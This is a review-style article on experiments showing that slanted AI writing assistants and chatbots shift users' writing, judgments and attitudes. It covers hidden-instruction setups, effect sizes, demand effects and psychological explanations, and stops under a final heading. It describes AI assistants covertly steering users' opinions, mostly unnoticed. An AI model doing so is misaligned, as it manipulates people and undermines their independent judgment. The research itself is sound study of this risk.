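# Experiments on how biased AI shifts human judgments and opinions

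## What counts as a shift caused by a biased AI

People write with AI systems, take advice from them and argue with them about politics. Many of these systems are biased, and a growing number of experiments test whether their users shift in the same direction. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant whose suggestions mostly took one side, and afterwards everyone answered a survey about social media.

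A difference between the groups' survey answers may or may not mean that the AI changed people's minds, depending on what the researchers measured and whom they compared.

### Bias and slant, judgments and attitudes

A judgment is an answer to a question of fact or perception, so it can be right or wrong. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. It is measured as the average signed error, which keeps each error's plus or minus sign, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

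Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, use a task that makes this easy to compute. A participant sees an array of 12 faces for half a second and decides whether the average expression is more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays really are more sad. Let C be 1 for each "sad" answer and 0 for each "happy" answer, over n arrays. Then

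Bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n − 0.5

Someone who calls 70 of 100 arrays sad has a bias of 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20, and someone who calls 30 sad has a bias of −0.20. This is an average signed error, where each happy array called sad counts as +1, each sad array called happy counts as −1, and each correct answer counts as 0. With 70 "sad" answers, the +1s outnumber the −1s by 20, so the average over 100 arrays is +0.20. The bias does not determine the person's accuracy, because a bias of +0.20 could come from 20 errors, all towards sad, or from 40 errors, 30 towards sad and 10 towards happy.

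For estimates on a scale, bias is the average error, where each error is the estimate minus the true value. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, people estimate what percentage of moving dots travel from left to right. Estimates of 55, 48 and 62 where the true values are 50, 40 and 60 give errors of +5, +8 and +2, so the bias is +5 points. Errors of +10 and −10 average to zero, so a person who makes them has no bias but a lot of noise, the statistical term for scatter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned in an interview with the bank UBS that people also use "bias" to mean the mental mechanism that produces errors, which is different from an average error.

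This arithmetic doesn't work for the question about social media, because there is no known correct answer. A lean on a question of opinion or politics is a slant, although researchers often use "bias" for both kinds of lean, including in the titles of their papers. A slanted AI might change a person's attitude, which Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define as someone's general evaluation of a person, object or issue. Researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people about them. Tormala and Rucker note that some scholars think people construct an attitude each time they need one, although the general view is that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them. If people partly base a survey answer on whatever they have just been thinking about, an assistant could change the answer without changing a lasting attitude.

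### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Following advice means changing an answer after seeing the AI's answer to the same question. Glickman and Sharot measure this directly by having participants judge an array and then showing them the AI's answer, after which they may revise their own. Older research covers this kind of influence fairly well. It includes Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people yielded to a plainly wrong majority, and work on automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output.

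An expressed opinion is the position a person takes in writing. Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges label each sentence of the posts as arguing that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. An expressed opinion can differ from the attitude the writer reports afterwards, because a person in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence without believing it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, also distinguishes the views people express in writing from the opinions they hold afterwards.

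A learned bias is one that earlier exposure to the AI causes in answers people later give without its help. Glickman and Sharot look for it in the answer a participant gives to each new array before seeing the AI's answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classify 60 images of tissue with the AI's recommendations on screen, learn that the AI has been disconnected, and classify 25 more on their own. Errors in the assisted part could be compliance. But if participants keep making the same errors on their own, and make them more often than people who never had the AI, compliance with advice on the screen cannot be the reason.

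An invented example shows how much these outcomes can differ. A town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars, and a researcher randomly assigns 100 residents to work with an AI and 100 to work without one. The residents first judge whether the street is busy or quiet in each of 40 photographs, half of which show it busy. Everyone may revise each answer once, but only the AI group sees the AI's answer before doing so, and the AI labels far too many photographs busy. All the residents then write a few sentences about the plan, and the AI group receives suggestions that favour closure. Finally, both groups answer a survey and then judge 40 new photographs without AI, half of which again show the street busy.

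| Outcome | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that residents changed, on average | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Sentences in favour of closure | 60% | 40% |
| Residents who support closure in the survey | 52% | 50% |
| New photographs that residents call busy, on average | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

These residents followed some of the AI's advice and wrote noticeably more in favour of closure. But their attitudes differ by only two points, a gap that chance alone would often produce between groups of 100, and they show no bias on the new photographs. Someone who saw only the texts would think the town now supported the plan. Conversely, a resident might reject the AI's answer every time and still end up calling quiet streets busy.

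### Random assignment, control groups and measuring beforehand

If the residents had chosen for themselves whether to use the AI, those who already wanted the street closed might have been keener on an assistant that agreed with them. Their texts would then have favoured closure even if the AI had influenced nobody. Random assignment prevents this because chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups start out alike on average. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide to research methods, explains that researchers can then interpret a difference between the groups as the effect of the treatment plus some random noise.

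The control group shows what would have happened without the biased AI. People improve with practice or get bored, and writing about an issue may itself change how they feel about it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the control group wrote without an assistant, so comparing it with the other groups mixes the effect of the assistant's slant with other effects of using an assistant, such as interruptions and ready-made phrases. One remedy is to give the control group a neutral AI. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. Another remedy is to test assistants with opposite slants, as Jakesch and colleagues also did. If opinions diverge between the group with the favourable assistant and the group with the critical one, the mere presence of an assistant cannot explain the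 difference.

Measuring each participant's bias before exposure can also make a small effect easier to detect. People's biases differ a lot, and subtracting each person's starting point removes much of this variation. If a participant's bias is +0.02 before working with the AI and +0.10 while working with it, the induced bias is 0.08.

Measuring the outcome before as well as after can greatly reduce the number of participants a study needs. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an estimate that a study which measures the outcome only afterwards needs around 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. With a measurement beforehand, it needs about 200 to 600, depending on how closely the earlier and later answers correlate. As a rule of thumb, the number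 needed is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is that correlation. At r = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.36, so the study needs roughly 360 people instead of 1,000.

Asking people for their opinion beforehand may affect their later answers, because they may stick to their earlier answer to look consistent or start thinking about the topic differently. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and found that they tend to give the same results. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults, but found that measuring beforehand makes effects look a little smaller. They still recommend measuring beforehand for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the distortion.

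Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, to avoid committing them to a position. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed at the start. This is a weaker substitute, since the assistant may already have affected how participants remembered their earlier views.

### How large is a shift, and could politeness explain it?

The plainest unit is the percentage point. In the invented example, 60% of sentences favour closure in one group and 40% in the other, a difference of 20 percentage points. (It is also a relative increase of 50%, which sounds more dramatic and describes the same data.)

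A difference in points on a rating scale is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often report an effect size called d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If one group averages 3.2 on a five-point scale, the other averages 3.0 and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d = (3.2 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average member of the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group.

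Dividing by the standard deviation makes studies with different scales partly comparable. If people had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift of 0.2 points would have given d = 0.4. The effect size also depends on the study's design. Lakens (2013), in the standard primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, treats comparisons between groups separately from comparisons of people with themselves, because some effect sizes for comparisons of people with themselves take into account how strongly the two measurements correlate. A before-and-after comparison can therefore give a larger d than a comparison between groups for the same shift in points.

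The data can also show a real shift that has nothing to do with persuasion. In a demand effect, participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and change their answers to help. Suppose the AI has no influence, but 10% of the people who used it guess the hypothesis and raise their answer by one point on the five-point scale. The group average rises by 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 points, which is a d of 0.1 when the standard deviation is 1.0. If 20% did this, d would be 0.2.

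Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants change their answers to fit what they think the researchers want. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers were looking for. On average the results did not change, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently change them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed checking individual studies by deliberately creating demand, measuring how far answers move, and using that to put bounds on what people would do without it. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally takes care of it. These findings are reassuring for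 a short online survey about social media, but may be somewhat less so for a long session in which the same AI repeatedly makes the same conspicuous mistake, because participants could find the study's purpose easier to guess.

### How researchers make a model biased

Researchers can bias an AI in several ways. Jakesch and colleagues used hidden instructions to create an opinionated model, meaning a language model set up to produce one side of an issue more often than the other. Their software inserted a hidden request to explain why social media is good (or bad) before the participant's text. It inserted a second request just before the last sentence, because the suggestions otherwise tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the opposite view. Other researchers write the AI's answers in advance. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute showed students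 a fictitious diagnostic system that gave correct advice on 50 of 60 tissue images and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had the same mix of dark and light cells. None of those ten appeared among the first ten images, so that participants would not lose trust at once. A bias can also come from skewed training labels, as when Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on human answers that already tilted slightly towards "sad". In all these cases the researchers know which way the AI leans, and with instructions or scripted answers they can also choose the direction and make the lean strong. Jakesch and colleagues did this to explore what such a model could do. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), researchers instead tested language models as released. They examined how the models leaned between the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, then had voters discuss politics with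 them. This is closer to what people meet in everyday use, but there is no otherwise identical model leaning the other way, so it is harder to attribute a shift to the lean itself.

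## Writing with an assistant that favours one opinion

Before 2023, most research on language models and persuasion looked at people who use a model to mass-produce advertising or misinformation. Jakesch and colleagues studied a less obvious kind of influence, which they named latent persuasion. It is the influence a language model has on its users when it produces some views more often than others. An autocomplete tool, for example, has to suggest a particular ending for a sentence, and if its suggestions mostly favour one side of an issue, that side becomes easier to write.

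Readers of a leaflet that argues for closing a town's high street to cars know that its author is trying to convince them. An assistant that keeps suggesting arguments for closure may have no such person behind it. Its slant may be an accident of training, and may differ between users or products. Jakesch and colleagues compare this influence to a nudge, such as the order of options on a form, which makes some choices more convenient without arguing for them. Anyone can see that order, but a slant in suggestions only shows up over many suggestions, and each user sees just a few.

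Users also feel that they are doing the writing themselves. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Other people then read the text as the user's own opinion, and even ordinary assistants can distort their picture of that opinion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from one of three leading models. Readers perceived the same writers differently when AI had helped them, even though the writers had edited and approved the text.

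### How the 2023 experiment worked

Baumler and Daumé's *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes experiments by Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text leaned positive, and more negative ones when it leaned negative. Jakesch and colleagues later had people write about a public issue, and also asked them for their attitudes afterwards.

Participants saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society, and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers chose a topic on which people had mixed views but were willing to deliberate. They randomly assigned 507 participants to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to write with one that criticised it.

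The assistant ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the software sent the text to the model together with the two hidden instructions that kept the model on one side. About 1.5 seconds into the pause, a suggestion began to appear in grey, letter by letter, and continued until it was at least two sentences long. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing.

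The model's suggestions usually followed the hidden instructions. Human judges labelled a sample and found that 86% of the complete sentences took the intended side, while 8% were balanced. When the model was finishing a sentence the writer had begun, only 62% of its suggestions took the intended side.

### What people wrote

A separate group of 500 judges labelled the 9,223 sentences in the posts. When more than one judge labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences arguing that it is bad for society and 28% that it is good.

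Both assistants shifted what people wrote towards the opinion the assistant favoured. The favourable assistant multiplied the odds that a sentence would argue that social media is good by 2.04 (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and the critical one multiplied the odds of the opposite argument by 2.0 (1.79 to 2.24). The paper describes this as being twice as likely, but the figures come from a logistic regression, which compares odds rather than probabilities. Doubling the odds raises a share of 28% (odds of 28 to 72) to about 44% (odds of 56 to 72), rather than 56%.

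To calculate an effect size, the researchers scored each sentence −1 for arguing that social media is bad, +1 for arguing that it is good, and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores for each post. Each assisted group differed from the control group by about 0.29 on this scale. The standard deviation was 0.58, so d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5. The researchers call this a large effect, although it is medium by the usual convention.

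People who wrote alone tended to open with two positive statements, follow them with two critical ones and end with a critical conclusion. Those who wrote with an assistant still grew more critical as they went along, but every part of their posts, from the first sentence on, leaned towards the opinion the assistant favoured.

### Did people accept suggestions just to finish quickly?

Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average, so they had a reason to accept the assistant's suggestions by pressing tab and move on. If most of them did this, the posts would show little beyond the participants' haste.

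The software recorded every keystroke, which made it possible to check how much of each post the model wrote. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences by themselves. Another 25% were joint work, typically a sentence that the person began and the model finished, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model. People varied widely, however. About one in four accepted none of the model's text, while one in ten let it write more than three-quarters of the post.

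The gap in expressed opinion between the assisted groups and the control group was larger among people who wrote quickly. It was 0.38 for those who finished in under 160 seconds, 0.20 (d = 0.34) for those who took four to six minutes, and 0.29 overall. Convenience therefore explains part of the effect on the text, but people who took their time still wrote posts that leaned the assistant's way. Because participants chose their own pace, the comparison can't show exactly how much of the effect was due to haste.

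The assistant also turned out to be a poor shortcut. *Reactive Writers*, which reanalyses the logs from this experiment, found that people with an assistant spent around 250 seconds on their post, against 269 seconds for people without one. That is a saving of about 7.5%, even though an average of 31% of their text came from the AI. Suggestions were on their screens for almost two minutes, and reading them took up time that they would otherwise have saved. (Participants could not have known this in advance, so some may still have hoped to finish sooner.)

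The survey is less open to this objection, because it offered no suggestions to accept.

### What people said they believed

After the writing task, everyone answered the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said it is and 33% said it is not. Among people who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said it is. The favourable assistant shifted answers by 0.22 standard deviations (d), and the critical one by 0.19 in the opposite direction.

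These effects are small, less than half the size of the effect on the text. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.12, so the true effects could plausibly be below 0.1 or above 0.3.

Since the two assistants shifted answers in opposite directions, the mere presence of an assistant can't explain the pattern.

### Did participants notice the slant or guess the purpose?

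Most participants did not object to the suggestions. When the assistant took the side that a person already favoured, only 10% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it took the opposite side, 30% said so, but more than half still agreed that they were. The question combined balance with reasonableness, and a suggestion can be reasonable but one-sided, so some people who agreed may have noticed the slant and not minded.

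Of the people whose opinion the assistant favoured, 84% said it was knowledgeable and had expertise, and only 15% of those whose opinion it opposed disagreed. A minority of each group said it had inspired or changed their argument, about 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second.

This lack of awareness makes a demand effect less likely. As further precautions, Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking the main attitude question immediately after the writing task, and they asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most said it was about opinions on social media or how people use writing assistants. Only about 14% mentioned that it might be about the assistants' effect on people's opinions.

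A rough calculation suggests that this 14% could not have produced the whole result. If they had all changed their answers to help and the assistant had influenced nobody, they would have had to move by an average of 0.22 / 0.14, or about 1.6 standard deviations, to shift the group average by 0.22 standard deviations. Answers in the control group split almost evenly between no, undecided and yes, so 1.6 standard deviations is about 1.3 steps on this scale. But even if all of them had answered yes, they would have moved only about one step on average, because a third of them would have said yes anyway. Demand could still account for some of the shift, and others may have guessed the purpose without mentioning it.

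### The missing starting point

The most serious weakness of the 2023 experiment is that participants reported their earlier opinions only after writing. The groups' answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment should have made their earlier opinions roughly equal.

The paper attributes this difference to the assistant. That is probably right, since the difference is more than twice what chance typically produces between groups of 500. But if the groups already differed slightly before the writing task, the assistant caused less of the difference in the survey than it seems. Answers given after the task can't show whether they did.

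The problem also affects every comparison between people who agreed with the assistant and people who disagreed. For example, a man who thinks social media is harmful might write with the assistant that favours it and adopt the assistant's view. If he then remembers always holding that view, the analysis counts him among those who agreed from the start. This could exaggerate how often people accept suggestions they already agree with, and the same miscounting makes the awareness figures less reliable.

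The experiment was also limited to participants in the United States. Six in ten leaned liberal, and each participant used the assistant only once. The experiment covered one topic, although AIhub reports that the team repeated it with another and again found that the assistants swayed people.

### Opinions measured weeks earlier

Much of the same team followed up with a stronger design. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance, which left less room to pick an analysis for its striking result.

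*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the experiment's purpose harder to guess.

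People who had used the assistant held attitudes nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". The average would shift by half a point if half the group moved one step towards the AI's side. The effect size depends on how widely the answers were spread. With a standard deviation of 1.0 points it would be d = 0.5, and with 1.5 points it would be about 0.33. Either would be larger than the effects on attitudes in 2023.

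Unlike the first experiment, the second recorded participants' opinions before the writing task. The researchers surveyed 1,097 people weeks in advance, then randomly assigned them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. In one example, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment.

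People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, and Dolan reports that the control group showed no such shift. Without that control group, news during those weeks could have explained the movement. The researchers could also compare each person's answer with their own earlier one, so differences between the groups at the start would not explain the shift.

| | 2023 experiment | 2026, first experiment | 2026, second experiment |
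|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topics | Social media | Standardised testing | Death penalty, felon voting, genetically modified organisms, fracking |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Direction of the slant | For in one group, against in another | For | One side on each topic |
| Opinion before writing | Recalled afterwards | Not part of the comparison | Measured weeks earlier |

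The wider range of topics matters because Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately avoided issues with entrenched views, whereas many Americans have firm opinions about the death penalty. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes moved towards the AI's position on all the topics. But with 1,097 people across four topics, there were only about 274 per topic, before dividing them into groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether some opinions are harder to shift than others.

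Other results matched those of 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the opinions in people's essays shifted along with their survey answers. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. Warnings about the bias did not reduce the shift.

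The later design was weaker in one respect, because the assistant took only one side on each topic and there was no second group to show whether the opposite suggestions would have pushed people the other way. Using liberal suggestions on some topics and conservative ones on others partly makes up for this. Both studies used an assistant that was deliberately slanted, so neither shows how far the milder slant of an ordinary product would move people.

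### Tests by other research groups

Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2026 papers. No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of the shift in attitudes. Related experiments by other researchers support an effect on what people write much more clearly than an effect on what they think.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students at Brac University in Bangladesh to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Students wrote either alone, with a neutral chatbot, or with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers. The researchers used a classifier to measure the share of sentences that were "agentic", meaning they described someone as independent,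 goal-directed or successful.

With the biased chatbot, the share of agentic sentences was 24 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 12 points among students who wrote alone and only 3 points with the neutral chatbot. Nearly all of the increase came from less agentic writing about women. Of the plans written with the biased chatbot, 71% recommended a job that fitted the stereotype for the person's gender, significantly more than in either of the other groups.

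The biased chatbot widened the gap by 12 or 13 points compared with students who wrote alone, but by 21 points compared with students who used the neutral chatbot. An experiment whose only control group writes without AI, like the one in 2023, may therefore underestimate the effect of the slant if a neutral assistant would have moved people in the opposite direction. These gaps are rough estimates, because each combination of chatbot and gender had only about 20 students. Hossain and colleagues also measured only the text, so the students' views of men and women may not have changed.

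In other experiments, AI suggestions had no clear effect on bias in people's writing. Hossain and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues in which students wrote peer reviews in German with AI suggestions. Their reviews showed no more gender bias than those of students without AI, but the suggestions showed no significant gender bias either, so there was no clear bias for the students to pick up. *When Stereotypes GTG*, in which people wrote stories with predictive text, is more informative. According to Hossain and colleagues, the stories remained stereotypical even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype. However, the model suggested only single words, which give a writer much less material than the whole sentences suggested in the 2023 experiment.

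The independent experiment that comes closest to testing attitudes is about hiring. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people read the résumés of two candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, and write an evaluation of each. An autocomplete tool described Jennifer with words such as "analytical" and "ambitious" in one group, "supportive" and "empathetic" in another, and neutrally in a third. Its suggestions for John were always neutral.

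The evaluations followed the suggestions closely. About 39% of the words about Jennifer came from the tool, and participants edited only 12% of the suggestions they accepted. Their ratings of her also shifted, though less consistently. Compared with the neutral group, people who received "supportive" suggestions rated her as warmer and friendlier, and people who received "analytical" suggestions rated her as less warm and friendly. Ratings of her leadership, experience and confidence did not differ reliably.

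Even the ratings that did change are weaker evidence about attitudes than they seem, because participants could see their own evaluations while they rated the candidates. Someone who has just described Jennifer as empathetic may give her a high score for warmth to match what they wrote. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, participants gave their own view of an issue, and other questions came between the writing and the main survey question.

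Hiring decisions differed little between the groups. About 44% of the people with the "analytical" suggestions gave Jennifer the job, compared with 41% of the neutral group and 39% of those with the "supportive" suggestions. The researchers expected this order, but chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time.

Liu and colleagues put more weight on salaries. In the neutral group, people offered Jennifer an average of $984 less than John, while in the "analytical" group the difference was only $356 and no longer statistically significant. They take this to mean that the suggestions removed the pay gap. However, a gap can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two gaps don't reliably differ from each other. The result for the "supportive" group also fits this interpretation poorly. If stereotypical descriptions lower a woman's pay, the gap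 should have been largest in that group, but it was $671, smaller than in the neutral group.

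## Why writing with a biased assistant changes attitudes

A biased assistant could influence people through the arguments in its suggestions or through the act of writing with them. If only the arguments had an effect, people who read them in a leaflet should change their minds just as much. The way an assistant presents its suggestions also matters if writing has an effect of its own. Psychologists have studied both kinds of influence for decades, mostly with people who wrote without help from software.

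### Five explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is that people get new information from the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that it may bring up benefits or drawbacks of social media that people would not have considered otherwise. If so, people who only read the same arguments should shift as much as people who write with the assistant, and people who already know the arguments should hardly shift.

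People may also defer to the assistant because they think it knows more than they do. If so, the same suggestions should have less effect when people believe they come from an unreliable source. Jakesch and colleagues discuss both this explanation and a more social one, that people sometimes treat computers like other people and may feel they owe a helpful assistant some agreement.

The other three explanations come from research, dating back to a 1954 paper by Janis and King, on people who argue for a position they don't hold. These people often end up closer to that position, and psychologists have disagreed about the reason ever since.

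Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) holds that inconsistent thoughts cause discomfort, which people try to relieve. If a woman who opposes standardised testing has just written in favour of it, she can't undo the essay, but she can decide that testing isn't so bad. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith offered people either a small or a large reward for acting against their attitudes. A large reward justifies the behaviour, so the theory predicts more attitude change after a small one. When people write with a biased assistant, the theory predicts discomfort and a shift in attitude among those who disagreed with the assistant but wrote its view anyway. People who agreed from the start have no inconsistency to resolve.

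Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, set out in papers published in 1965 and 1967, explains attitude change without assuming that people feel discomfort. Bem proposed that people partly work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do. They rely on this most when they have no clear feeling about the matter. A man who has never thought much about testing might look at his favourable essay and conclude that he must be in favour. Attitudes should therefore shift toward what people wrote, and the shift should be largest among those whose views were weak.

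Elms and Janis (1965) and Janis and Gilmore (1965) described biased scanning, in which someone who agrees to argue for one side looks for arguments that support it and neglects the rest. When a survey then asks for their attitude, the arguments that come to mind are mostly from that side. When people write with a biased assistant, the software does much of this search. Under this explanation, the shift in attitude should depend on which arguments people considered, even if they never wrote them down, and should shrink if something reminds them of the other side.

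The biased scanning account predicts that a generous payment will make people search harder for supporting arguments and so change their attitudes more, whereas dissonance theory predicts that they will change less. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* (1977) describes two experiments that varied the payment. Payment did not affect which arguments people attended to or their attitudes, so the results supported neither prediction.

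### Writing for one side without an AI

The largest test of cognitive dissonance to date suggests that one-sided writing changes attitudes, though not in the way the theory's standard version predicts. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees, which students dislike. The laboratories reminded some students that they were free to refuse and simply told others to write. A third group wrote about other policies.

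Reminding students that they could refuse made almost no difference to how much their attitudes changed, although students who feel free to refuse should experience more dissonance because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. On a nine-point scale, support for the policy rose by 1.00 points among students who had the reminder and 0.97 among those who did not, compared with 0.47 among those who wrote about other policies. The difference between 1.00 and 0.47 corresponds to an effect size of d = 0.31, somewhat larger than the attitude effects of roughly 0.2 in the 2023 co-writing experiment. The comparison is loose because these students had to argue entirely for one side, while the people with an assistant could write what they liked.

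The students who argued for higher fees also reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote about other policies. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no such feelings. But the students who felt worst ended up less favourable to the policy, and under dissonance theory discomfort should push people towards it. This is not decisive either, because the students who most disliked the policy may have felt worst and also been the hardest to persuade. The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments, which is close to biased scanning.

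People's attitudes may change even before they write anything. In the main experiment in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969), 50 students first said whether they preferred a general or a specialised college education. They then learned which side they would have to defend in an essay, judged ten short arguments from both sides and stated their opinions again, all before writing. Students assigned to defend specialised education ended up about two points more favourable to it, on a 20-point scale, than students with the same initial preference who were assigned to defend general education.

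Expecting to write also changed how students judged the arguments. Students preparing to defend their own view mostly accepted arguments for it and rejected those against it, while those preparing to defend the opposite view accepted about as many arguments from each side. The simplest form of self-perception doesn't explain this shift, because the students had no essay yet from which to infer their attitude. Dissonance might explain it, because they had gone along with an assignment that contradicted their views. But the result fits most easily with explanations based on what people attend to.

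### The same arguments as a list

Dolan reports that in the 2026 experiment on standardised testing, autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes more than a list of the AI's arguments did.

This rules out the idea that the arguments persuade people equally however they encounter them. New information could still be part of the explanation, because the list may have changed some minds too. People may also learn more from the arguments when they see them in autocomplete. They can skim a list in a few seconds, but a suggestion appears where they are writing, when they have paused and may be looking for something to say, so they may read it more carefully.

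Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They attribute part of the influence to the assistant getting people to include biased views in their own writing. That is plausible, but the comparison shows only that something about co-writing adds to the influence, not what it is, because the two groups differed in several other ways. Autocomplete gave people its arguments one at a time, adapted them to what they had just typed and offered sentences ready for use, while the list appeared once, before people had written anything. The people who read the list also wrote an essay afterwards, so they too could have repeated its arguments and inferred their own attitudes from what they wrote.

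Other evidence against a purely informational explanation is weaker. In their 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that posts favored the assistant's side from the first sentence, and they argue that convincing arguments should have had a gradual effect. But the assistant made its first suggestion as soon as a writer paused, so even the first sentence could reflect an argument the writer had just read. The finding is also about what people wrote, and their attitudes may have changed at a different pace. The researchers also report that most people did not notice the slant or its influence, but people can learn from an argument without noticing that all the arguments they see come from one side.

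The evidence is mixed on whether attitudes change because people defer to the assistant. Most participants in the 2023 experiment called the assistant knowledgeable, including many who disagreed with it, but some may have rated it highly because it had already persuaded them. Participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to follow the suggestions, and the experiment presented the assistant as a tool, without a name or personality. None of the co-writing experiments varied how expert the assistant seemed, which would have tested deference directly.

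### People who accepted no suggestions

Roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant in the 2026 experiment did not accept a single suggested word. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted as well. In the same article, Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, said that attitudes shifted "even including" these people. That could also mean only that the average shift remained when the analysis included them.

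If people who read the AI's suggestions but didn't use them still changed their attitudes, then the influence doesn't depend on accepting the suggestions. This would support explanations based on new information or biased scanning, which could work through reading alone.

Self-perception or dissonance could still change the attitudes of people who accept none of the assistant's suggestions, because they may write something different from what they would have written alone. If the assistant suggests that tests help talented pupils from poor families, a writer might ignore the suggestion but then make the same point with the example of a cousin who won a scholarship. The software would record no accepted words, but the essay would contain an argument for testing, and the writer could infer from it that they favour testing.

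Another difficulty is that people chose whether to accept suggestions, even though the experiment assigned the assistant at random. Those who accepted none are therefore a selected group, and researchers can't easily identify similar people in the control group. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same happened in 2026, those who accepted none probably started out more opposed to testing than the control group, so a direct comparison would understate how far they moved. Other differences, such as their confidence as writers or knowledge of schools, could distort the comparison in either direction.

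Jakesch and colleagues cite the assistant's strong influence on people who often accepted its suggestions as evidence for self-perception and related explanations. Selection also weakens this evidence. People who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, so their views may have come before their behaviour.

### How suggestions change what people write about

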